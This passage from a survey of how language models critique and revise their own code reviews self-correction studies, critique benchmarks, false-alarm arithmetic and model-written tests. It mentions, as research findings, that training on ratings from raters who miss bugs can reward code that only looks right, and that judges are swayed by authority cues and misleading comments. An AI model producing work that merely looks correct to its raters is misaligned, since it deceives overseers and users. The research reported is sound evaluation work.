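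These prompts were few-shot too. The example critiques identified a specific part of the answer and proposed a specific change. In one case the model had written a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*. Its critique was that the loop was slow and should be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revised function used.

Self-Refine improved GPT-4's results on both of the study's code tasks, which were making programs faster and making them more readable, not fixing bugs. The share of programs the model made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and the readability score rose from 27.4 to 56.2. On mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own mathematics answers in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on mathematics exceeded five points.

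This difference is understandable because almost any program could be faster or clearer. A critic that always finds something wrong will therefore usually be right about speed or clarity, but when the program is correct it will report bugs that don't exist.

Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions from the mathematics and code-speed tasks. In 61% the critique had proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33% it had misidentified where the error was. Only 6% failed because the model carried out good advice badly. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, couldn't reliably write critiques in the required format, and even with correct feedback it often repeated its answer or invented a conversation.

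### How self-criticism can lower accuracy

A critic that finds real bugs can still do more harm than good if it also persuades the model to change correct programs. The net change in the share of correct programs is:

Net change = (share wrong × detection rate × fix rate) − (share right × false-alarm rate × breakage rate)

Suppose that 40% of a model's programs are wrong. The model detects half of these and fixes 30% of the ones it detects, which raises accuracy by 6 percentage points (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). It also wrongly flags 20% of the correct programs and breaks half of those, which lowers accuracy by 6 points (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5). Its overall accuracy is therefore unchanged.

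The same critic does more harm as the first programs improve. If 90% of them are right, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points and the loss grows to 9 points. A stronger model therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate to break even.

*MatSciBench* (2025) shows this pattern in materials science. When five models without extended reasoning reviewed their answers, they improved 233 and made 342 worse. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had identified a problem that didn't exist. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, where there were more right answers that could be made wrong.

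### Using the correct answer to decide when to stop

Some early experiments avoided these losses by checking each answer against the correct one and stopping as soon as they matched. This inflates the result because the check prevents the model from changing right answers and identifies the wrong ones for it. In the example above, the loss disappears and the detection rate becomes 100%. If the fix rate stays at 30%, the model gains 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 points, instead of nothing.

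Random guessing can look like self-correction under this rule. If a model answers 60% of five-option questions correctly and picks another option at random whenever it is wrong, a quarter of those guesses will be right. Its score will rise from 60% to 70% without any reasoning.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the procedure with and without the correct answers on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives the accuracies in percent, and its last column shows accuracy after two rounds.

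| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopping when correct | Model decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop, but all fell otherwise. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

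The wording of the request probably explains some of the drop in scores. On GSM8K, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. Llama-2's score still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds with that second prompt.

Huang and colleagues found another source of inflated gains in one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing sentences that use a long list of concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use all of them, but the feedback step pointed out any that were missing. The original study reported that coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, a later version of GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction reduced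 this to 75.1%. The same problem would arise in a coding task if only the critique mentioned a time limit.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found both flaws in several well-known studies, including an experiment with Reflexion, a method in which the model keeps written reflections on its failures. They found no major study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks through prompted self-feedback alone under fair conditions, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

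The survey treats Self-Debugging with a code interpreter as a fair test, because a program can be run only after it has been written. It is also fair to stop the loop when the public tests pass, but stopping it when the hidden tests pass would give the model information it wouldn't have in normal use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "correction under privileged supervision" and recommends feeding test results into the loop only if the deployed system will have them too.

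### Judging plausible but wrong programs

Most of this evidence comes from questions rather than code. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested code directly in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, using what they call counterfeit programs, which are incorrect, model-written programs that still pass a weak check. For HumanEval, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of the extended tests. The first version of `second_largest` is a mistake of this kind.

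The researchers showed models equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs, along with the task descriptions, and asked which programs were correct. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 answered correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their most common mistake was accepting counterfeits as correct. GPT-4 reached about 80% and had no such bias.

In one example, a function had to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. The faulty program only counted the two kinds of bracket, so it would accept a closing bracket that came first. GPT-3.5 judged this program correct, but handled the order properly when asked to write the function itself. A model may be able to solve a problem and still miss the mistake in a finished program. Across the set, counterfeits for problems that a model solved easily were no easier for it to detect.

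Gu and colleagues also asked models to predict what a program would output on a given input. The models often gave the output of the correct program instead. This error is a particular risk for imagined traces. A model that reads `sorted(xs)[-2]` and assumes it does what the task requires will produce a trace that ends in 3.

In the repair test, the prompt labelled the program as wrong but gave no details, so the models did not have to detect that it was wrong. Even so, in nearly every setting they were less likely to repair a counterfeit than to write a correct program from scratch. DeepSeek-Coder had the best result, on HumanEval, where repair beat fresh sampling on 35 of 81 problems. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) similarly found that small models' retries did worse than blind resampling when the prompt added only the failed code.

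It isn't clear whether models are worse at spotting their own mistakes than those of other models. Gu and colleagues found no sign that a model judged its own programs less accurately than other models' programs. In *RiddleBench* (2025), however, the reasoning model QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own solutions to logic puzzles only 17.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for flaws in another model's solutions. The two sets of flawed solutions may not have been equally difficult to judge.

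### Self-review by current models

Reasoning models may catch their own mistakes before they give a first answer, so the benefit of a separate review depends on how many mistakes are left.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model wrote a program for each problem and then reviewed it once, without running it. The prompts were zero-shot and told the reviewer to return the original program if it was correct.

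Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured the same kind of revision on tasks other than code. These included SAT, in which the model looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical expression, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and difficult reasoning questions from BBEH. Both studies counted the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so their results can be put directly into the formula. All figures are percentages of the full set of problems.

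| Model and task | First answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, LiveCodeBench | 71.6 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, LiveCodeBench | 91.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |

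With no outside feedback, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failed programs and broke 6 of the 83 that had passed, a clear change from 2023. Claude broke only 3 of its 106 correct programs but fixed only 3 of the 10 wrong ones, and the review raised the cost per problem by 72%.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done most of the checking in its first attempt. That attempt took 86 seconds on average, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, or 68 with the review included. The review may therefore have given GPT-5.5 thinking time that Claude had already used in its first attempt. The experiment didn't compare review with a single longer attempt, or with several fresh attempts and a way to choose between them.

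The SAT result shows that revision is much easier when the model can check its answer. The model only has to substitute the values into the formula, and it almost never turns a correct solution into a wrong one. Across the BBEH tasks, Stav and colleagues found larger gains where answers were easier to verify. The HLE gain is harder to interpret, because a model that gets most multiple-choice questions wrong can improve just by switching options. Code falls between easy and hard to verify, because a model can check one input by hand, but a correct program has to work on every input.

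Other recent studies measured only whether models recognise faulty code, and their detection rates look fairly high:

- In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that a theorem prover had shown to be insecure, and recognised 70 of them. The set contained no secure programs, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100%.
- In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models converted old Python 2 code to Python 3 and then checked whether it still behaved the same way. They caught about 68% of the changes in behaviour, but the rate varied widely, and one model approved all of its own errors.

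A typical error in the second study involves division. In Python 2, `7/2` gives 3, but in Python 3 it gives 3.5. Several models correctly explained this difference at the start of their review but then wrongly concluded that the converted code behaved identically.

False alarms also remain common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often misjudge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more detailed review prompts can make this worse.

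*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often ten current agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accepted wrong code and rejected correct code. Each agent reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of work from real Python projects, of which half were wrong and about a tenth were the agent's own. The agents could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41–58% of the correct code. For every model, the share of wrong code it rejected was at most 15 percentage points higher than the share of correct code it rejected.

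These were hard cases. Every faulty version came from an agent that could test its code before submitting it as finished, so the agent had probably already fixed the most obvious mistakes. A model that reviews first drafts, as GPT-5.5 did on LiveCodeBench, has easier bugs to find.

Cuadron and Gupta also tested the effect of telling agents that their work had failed. In a series of consecutive requests on the same project, agents that received no feedback repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests by the next request. A single message that verification had failed, with no details, raised this to 28–60%. They then sent the same message about correct work to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and the work still passed after about 98% of these needless repair rounds. For agents that can run their code, false alarms may now break working code so rarely that they mostly just waste time, and the greater problem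 is failing to notice errors.

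## How critique ability is measured

Judging whether a program is correct, explaining its fault and giving advice that leads to a correct revision are separate abilities, and a high score on one may be weak evidence of the others. For example, a function meant to return the second-largest distinct value in a list might use `return sorted(xs)[-2]`, which fails when the largest value is repeated. A model can correctly judge this code wrong but blame the sort order. It can also explain that duplicates stay in the list and still write a revision that fails.

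| Ability | Example for `second_largest` | How researchers score it | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | "Incorrect" | Compare the verdict with the test results | 50% if half the programs are wrong |
| Explaining | "The list still contains both 5s" | Compare with known flaws, or have a person or model rate it | No fixed value |
| Advising | "Remove duplicates before sorting" | Test the revised program | The share that was right already, for a model that changes nothing |

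Open-loop evaluation scores a critic's verdict or explanation by itself, while closed-loop evaluation scores the revision that follows. Verdicts take the least work to score, because a program only has to be tested once and the result can be used to score every critic's verdict on it.

### Google's CriticBench

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built an early benchmark of verdicts, called CriticBench, from the output of Google's PaLM-2 models:

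1. Five sizes of PaLM-2 answered questions from GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A version with extra training on code also wrote HumanEval programs. With 100 samples per model for each programming problem and 64 for each other question, this produced about 780,000 responses.
2. The researchers labelled the programs by running HumanEval's tests, and the other responses by comparing them with the known answers.
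3. For each question and model, they kept one right and one wrong response, which left about 15,000. They chose wrong programs from those that had passed the most tests without passing all of them.
4. They dropped the responses of the two smallest models, which were very poor, and questions of unsuitable difficulty. For HumanEval, they removed only the easier problems, where right programs outnumbered wrong ones.

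Step 3 selects near misses like the first version of `second_largest`, which passes any test in which the largest number appears only once. A program that sorted the list in the wrong direction would fail most tests and be too easy to reject.

The final benchmark has 3,234 items. Its code portion, Critic-HumanEval, contains 541 correct and 541 incorrect programs. Random guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy. The programs come from at most 164 problems, so many are attempts at the same one.

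The critics were given a few worked examples, wrote an analysis of each response and ended with a verdict, which was the only part scored. A missing verdict was scored as "correct", so a model that never followed the format would also have scored 50%.

Medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as guessing on all three portions. The largest PaLM-2 did clearly better on mathematics and TruthfulQA, but reached only 54.14% on code, the best result of any model that had only been pretrained. Luo and colleagues conclude that critique is an emergent ability, meaning one that appears only when models are large enough. Their conclusion rests mainly on one large model, which was barely better than chance on code.

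Luo and colleagues also had each size of PaLM-2 judge its own responses. Larger models did better on mathematics, but every size did poorly on code. They suggest that a model can catch an arithmetic slip by rechecking its answer, but that a misconception behind a wrong answer will also mislead the model when it critiques that answer. Misreading a specification is probably more like a misconception.

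The critics were more accurate on questions that the models usually answered correctly. Gu and colleagues found no such advantage for counterfeit programs. The two studies selected their programs differently, so the benefit of knowing how to solve a problem may depend on how subtle the mistake is.

A model with modest critique ability can still be useful for filtering answers. On GSM8K, Luo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. When the answers disagreed a lot, they discarded those that the model itself judged wrong and took the most common remaining answer. Compared with an unfiltered vote, this raised accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2 and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. Voting is harder to apply to code, since two correct programs rarely match word for word.

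A second benchmark named CriticBench appeared in 2024, as Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CriticEval*. Zicheng Lin and colleagues built it from five kinds of reasoning task, and it tests correction as well as judgement. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,825 public items for the 2024 benchmark and no public release for Google's. A "CriticBench score" for a recent model therefore almost certainly refers to the newer benchmark.

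### Choosing between two programs

CodeJudgeBench measures judgement on harder problems. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, started from 1,055 competition problems in LiveCodeBench and built 5,352 pairs, each with one right and one wrong candidate. There are three kinds of pair:

- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge sees a problem and two programs.
- In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two attempted fixes.
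- In test writing (840 pairs), it sees two tests for the same problem, one of which has the wrong expected output.

Strong models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the candidate programs and tests. LiveCodeBench's own tests determined which programs were correct, and its stored outputs determined which candidate tests were correct. The judge can't run any code. It sees each pair in both orders, and its score is the average over the two, so random guessing and always picking the first candidate both score 50%.

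These are the accuracies, in percent, for seven of the 26 judges:

| Judge | Reasoning model | Code generation | Code repair | Test writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 74.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
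| Self-Taught 70B | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | No | 54.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 | 52.9 |

Reasoning mattered more than size. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught, a Meta judge with almost nine times as many parameters, by nine points on average. But it was close to guessing when it judged tests, a task that gives the judge no program or error message to examine.

Jiang and colleagues also divided the pairs into easy, medium and hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.2% of the hard code-generation pairs right, and Qwen3-8B got 47.8%. These scores are low partly because the researchers defined a pair as hard if few of the leading judges had got it right.

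A repair loop usually has only one program to judge, which is harder than choosing between two. When the judges rated each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-8B rated the right program higher in 38.7% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 9.7%, and the rest were ties. The 71.2% it scored when it saw both programs together is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well it would decide whether a single program needs repair.

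The judges' verdicts also depended on factors that don't affect whether a program works. Swapping the order of the candidates changed accuracy by up to 14 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least. Deleting the comments from the code lowered average accuracy by about one point across 12 judges. In the conference version of the paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that renaming variables or adding misleading comments made the verdicts unstable. Comments can help a judge work out what the code is for, but a judge that relies on them might approve the faulty `second_largest` if the line above it read "duplicates removed".

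In an example from *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), a judge correctly rejected a program, then accepted it after the researchers added a cue that lent it authority. In the later version, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that judges remained vulnerable to such cues even when they had to write test cases before scoring.

Some programs are harder to judge than others, whoever reviews them. In a further test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five samples for the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 81.9% of comparisons when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the samples, but in only 42.5% when it had written them itself. Claude Sonnet 4 showed nearly the same pattern, with 73.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs and 44.3% on Gemini's. Gemini probably scored low on its own programs because the incorrect ones were more convincing, not because it has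 a blind spot for its own mistakes. A fair test of self-critique needs other critics to judge the same programs.

A benchmark can also require the model to classify a program as correct, failing to compile, crashing, returning a wrong answer or taking too long. Guessing is right less often than when the only choices are right and wrong, and would be right 20% of the time if these five categories were equally common. The category doesn't identify the faulty line, but it helps with repair, since a program that is too slow may need a different algorithm, while one that crashes may need only a check for an empty list.

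### Scoring the explanation

A correct verdict can accompany a poor explanation. Tang and colleagues had people assess critiques from the 2024 CriticBench and compared their ratings with the verdicts:

| Human rating of the critique | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low quality | 26.0% | 4.1% |

In this sample, the verdict was a poor guide to a critique's quality. The raters gave a high rating to 68% of the critiques with the right verdict and 78% of those with the wrong one, so a benchmark that scored only verdicts would not have helped find the good critiques. A critique with the wrong verdict can still be valuable if the model describes the flaw and then dismisses it. For example, some models explained how division had changed in Python 3 but still approved the converted code.

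CriticEval scores explanations directly. Lan and colleagues collected about 100 inputs for each of nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, mathematics and two forms of coding, one with execution results and one without. Models of varying strength wrote the responses, and human raters, helped by GPT-4-turbo, sorted them into low, medium and high quality. The researchers also added correct responses, because critics often find fault with those. GPT-4-turbo then drafted a reference critique of each response, using the correct answer for mathematics and code, and human experts revised it.

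The benchmark divides critique into four dimensions. The table gives the scores of one large model and two small ones, averaged over the tasks:

| Dimension | What the model does | Measure | Guessing | GPT-4-turbo | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rates and explains one response | Correlation with human ratings, × 100 | 0 | 63.5 | 43.7 | 20.8 |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two responses | Percentage right in both orders | 25 | 57.3 | 27.9 | 5.3 |
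| Correction | Revises a response | Percentage right afterwards | No fixed value | 69.7 | 38.2 | 21.0 |
| Meta-feedback | Rates another model's critique | Correlation with human ratings, × 100 | 0 | 62.9 | 31.7 | 5.7 |

The correction figures cover only mathematics and code, where the researchers could check the result automatically. In the comparison task, a model must pick the better of two responses both when it is shown first and when it is shown second. A model that chose at random would succeed a quarter of the time, and one that always chose the first response would never succeed. Llama-2-7B's score of 5.3% therefore suggests that it mostly chose by position.

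For the written explanations, GPT-4 compared each critique with the human-revised reference and scored it from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. GPT-4-turbo scored 7.84, Mistral-7B 4.70 and Llama-2-7B 3.44. GPT-4's scores agreed closely with human judgements when it had the references, and much less closely without them. The method may still favour GPT-4-turbo, which drafted the references.

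Across models, mathematics and code were harder than the other tasks for feedback, comparison and correction. Better responses were also harder to critique.

More recent benchmarks use reviews of real software. *SWR-Bench* has 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from GitHub, each with a verified list of problems. A model checks whether a review mentions these problems, and its assessments agree with people's about 90% of the time. Checking against a list is more objective than rating a review's overall quality, but a reviewer gets no credit for finding a real bug that isn't on the list.

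The scoring method can change which model appears best. In *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), GPT-5 came first with 64.8 when a model rated the reviews. Under fixed rules that compared each comment's location, meaning and defect type with a reference, it scored only 18.3, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 33.3. GPT-5 may have written helpful comments about problems other than those in the reference, or comments that only sounded helpful. The two scores aren't enough to tell which.

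It is also hard to show that such a benchmark measures what it should. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) checks whether, as expected, stronger models do better and the Reflexion method beats a single attempt. The second check is a poor one because reflection without new information has often failed to help, so a benchmark on which Reflexion lost might still be measuring critique correctly.

### Scoring the revision

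In RealCritic, Tang and colleagues judge a critique by the answer it leads to. The model receives a question and a proposed solution, writes a critique and then gives a corrected solution. The benchmark scores only that corrected solution. It contains no code, and its 2,093 questions come from five mathematics datasets and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science.

About half of the proposed solutions are right. Tang and colleagues preferred wrong solutions by strong models, which contain more detailed reasoning to examine, and right solutions by weak models, which often reach the answer by a confused route. In a separate condition, the model critiques its own solution. The accuracies are in percent:

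| Model | Answering alone | After critiquing its own answer | After critiquing another model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

A model that returned every supplied solution unchanged would score about 50% in the last column, and all six models did better. But a model could also score points there by ignoring the solution and solving the problem itself, though Tang and colleagues worded the prompt to discourage this and checked for it. Each model's own score in the first column is a more demanding baseline, and only Mistral Large and o1-mini scored higher in the last column than in the first. GPT-4o scored lower, so it would have got more questions right by answering them from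 scratch.

The losses came largely from right answers being changed to wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, half of the solutions that GPT-4o received were right, but only 30.5% were right after its corrections. An open-loop score would count the mistaken verdicts, but not how many right answers were lost because of them.

o1-mini was the only model that improved its own answers on average, and Tang and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning. Most of the gain came from two datasets on which its first answers were strangely poor. It scored 20.1% on College Math, where the other models scored between 40% and 46%, and then 44.1% after self-critique. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it went from 68.1% to 87.5%. Across the other six datasets, its accuracy fell by about three points on average. Some of its first answers may have been right but in a format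 that the scoring program couldn't read, in which case the critique step fixed the format.

For code, the closed loop is easy to build because tests can grade the revision. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) includes a self-repair task in which a model receives error feedback on a faulty program and revises it. This measures the use of feedback more than critique, since the model is told that the program failed. Separate tasks in the benchmark measure how well a model predicts what a program will output and what a test should expect. A critic needs these skills when it can't run the code.

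A closer equivalent to RealCritic is to have the model review a program without test results and then run the revision. *Adversarial Review* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. The model solved 77% of them both with and without a round of self-critique. The paper attributes this to the critic and the writer being the same model and making the same mistakes. The total would also stay the same if self-critique fixed as many programs as it broke, so a closed-loop benchmark should report both numbers.

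Xiang and colleagues report both, and their results show how much the score depends on the programs under review. GPT-5.5's review improved its own programs. Claude Opus 4.7's programs were better to begin with, and GPT-5.5's review lowered their pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, a drop of ten programs out of 116.

Another measure is the fix rate, the share of previously failed items that pass after the next revision. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on vaguely specified requests over several rounds, Kimi-K2.6 completed 44.3% of the work in the first round and fixed 66.0% of the failed tasks in the second. Several models with better first drafts had lower fix rates. The measure separates skill at repair from skill at writing, but it doesn't count working features that the revision breaks, so an agent could have a high fix rate without improving the code overall.

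Closed-loop scores combine the critic's ability with the reviser's. A score can be low because a weak reviser failed to use good advice, or high because a strong one succeeded despite bad advice. To compare critics, an experimenter has to give all their critiques to the same reviser. ConvCodeWorld instead gives advice from one source to many revisers, so it measures how well models use feedback.

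### The gap between judging and explaining

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to compare three abilities on one scale: generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and critiquing them. The method is to sample two answers to a question and measure how much the result improves when the model helps to choose between them.

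Suppose that a model answers 60% of questions correctly, which is its generation score. If the model picks whichever of two answers it thinks is less likely to be flawed, accuracy might rise to 75%, which is its discrimination score. For the critique score, the model critiques each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen. Suppose that this gives 70%. The gap is then 15 points between generation and discrimination, 10 between generation and critique, and 5 between critique and discrimination. Perfect selection would reach 84%, since both answers are wrong 16% of the time.

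A positive gap between critique and discrimination means the model can identify some bad answers but can't give a reason that a person accepts. For example, it might rate `sorted(xs)[-2]` as probably wrong but be unable to point to duplicates as the problem.

Saunders and colleagues trained models to write and critique summaries of one aspect of a text. They found a positive gap on this task, meaning that the models' direct judgments of quality were a better guide than their critiques, and the gap didn't shrink as the models improved. They also found a positive gap on logic puzzles in which the model must satisfy a set of conditions. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the critiques were the better guide. The method slightly favors critiques because a person checks them, so invalid complaints do no harm.

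A positive gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model has detected a specific flaw. In the summarisation task, it might have inferred from a careless writing style that the summary was poor. A code judge could similarly judge a program likely to be faulty because it looks like a beginner's work.

Code is one of the study's main motivations, although it had no programming task. Checking a program thoroughly takes time and expertise, and developers train many models on human ratings. If the raters miss bugs, training can reward programs that only look right. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

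A critic can help because confirming a bug is usually easier than finding one. Someone who missed the bug in `second_largest` can quickly check the claim that it fails on [5,5,3]. Saunders and colleagues measured this effect on summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with eight critiques written by a model. The writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so people weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. Later researchers trained critics specifically to find bugs in code.

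### False alarms when most programs are right

Most of these benchmarks contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In practice, a good model's programs are mostly right, so a larger share of a critic's warnings would be false alarms, even if its error rates stayed the same.

Suppose that a critic flags 80% of wrong programs and also flags 20% of right ones. If 90 out of 100 programs are right, it flags 8 of the 10 wrong programs and 18 of the 90 right ones. Only 8 of its 26 flags are correct, or 31%. The general formula is

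Share of flags that are correct = (share wrong × detection rate) / (share wrong × detection rate + share right × false-alarm rate)

The same critic gives very different results as the programs improve:

| Right programs per 100 | Wrong programs flagged | Right programs flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| 80 | 16 | 16 | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| 90 | 8 | 18 | 8 of 26 (31%) |
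| 95 | 4 | 19 | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The critic's accuracy is 80% in every row because it misjudges 20% of both correct and buggy programs. Accuracy can also make a useless critic look good. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, a critic that approves all 100 is 90% accurate but never finds a bug.

For 80% of its flags to be correct at that level, this critic could flag only 2 of the 90 right programs, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. A benchmark should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that users can work out how likely a flag is to be correct on their own programs. A score on pairs, such as CodeJudgeBench's, gives neither rate.

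If a person has to investigate each flag, the critic in the example wastes 18 investigations to find 8 bugs.

### Label errors, leaked problems and outdated scores

Code benchmarks can mislabel a program when their tests miss a bug. Luo and colleagues give an example from Critic-HumanEval in which a function has to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The program uses "less than or equal to" where the description requires "less than", so for the list [1.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 1.0, it returns true, although the numbers are exactly 1.0 apart. HumanEval's tests didn't catch this, so the benchmark labels the program correct and counts a critic as wrong if it points out the bug.

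Such errors lower the best possible score. If programs labelled correct make up half the benchmark and 10% of them are actually wrong, a perfect critic scores 95%. At the 30% error rate that Li and colleagues estimated for accepted HumanEval programs, it would score 85%, although that rate is probably too high for Critic-HumanEval. Labels marking programs as wrong are more reliable, since each of those programs failed at least one test. CodeJudgeBench uses LiveCodeBench's more extensive tests, but some wrong programs could still have passed them.

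Leaked problems can instead raise scores, because a critic that has memorized the published solution can compare it with the program under review. Jiang and colleagues make this especially easy by prompting general-purpose judges to write their own solution before choosing. They took problems from LiveCodeBench because it regularly adds new ones, but the problems they used date from May 2023 to April 2025, so models trained since then may have seen them.

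Many of the older scores are also a poor guide to current models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 96.3% of HumanEval's problems after several repair rounds. Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the coding questions in JudgeBench, an older benchmark for judges. They attribute this partly to the candidate answers, because weaker models such as GPT-4o wrote them and made more obvious mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, averaged 82.1% on CodeJudgeBench, where stronger models wrote the candidates.

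## Tests written by the model itself

Most programming requests come without tests, so the model usually has to write some. It reads the task description, makes up inputs and predicts the correct output for each one. The computer then runs the program on those inputs, and the model repairs the program if any output differs from the prediction.

The weak point is the prediction. Suppose the model overlooks the word "distinct" while writing tests for `second_largest` and produces a test that expects 5 for the list [5,5,3], where the right answer is 3. The same test can do two kinds of damage:

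| Program | Output on [5,5,3] | Test result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` (correct) | 3 | Fails | The model removes `set` and breaks the program |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` (faulty) | 5 | Passes | The loop ends with the bug still in place |

A correct program that fails its tests is a false negative, and a faulty program that passes them is a false positive. A false positive can occur even when the tests are correct, since a correct test on [1,2,3] also misses the bug.

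*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes two kinds of bad test in model-written repairs. Some expect an output that contradicts the developer's fix, and others pass on the model's patch but fail on the developer's. Showing the model the faulty code while it writes tests makes bad tests more likely. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code expected the buggy behavior, and only 2.98% exposed the bug. Writing the tests from the task description alone avoids this influence, but a model that misread the description once may misread it again.

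A wrong test is still easier to handle than a wrong verbal critique. A model that criticises its code in words can be mistaken about both what the program does and what it should do. Running a test shows what the program does, such as returning 3 on [5,5,3], so only the expected output is a guess. A system can therefore discard that guess and keep the observed result, or compare the guess with others. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen, Wang and Qu rank feedback from formal verifiers highest and a model's unaided self-assessment lowest. Self-written tests presumably belong in between.

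### How often the tests are right

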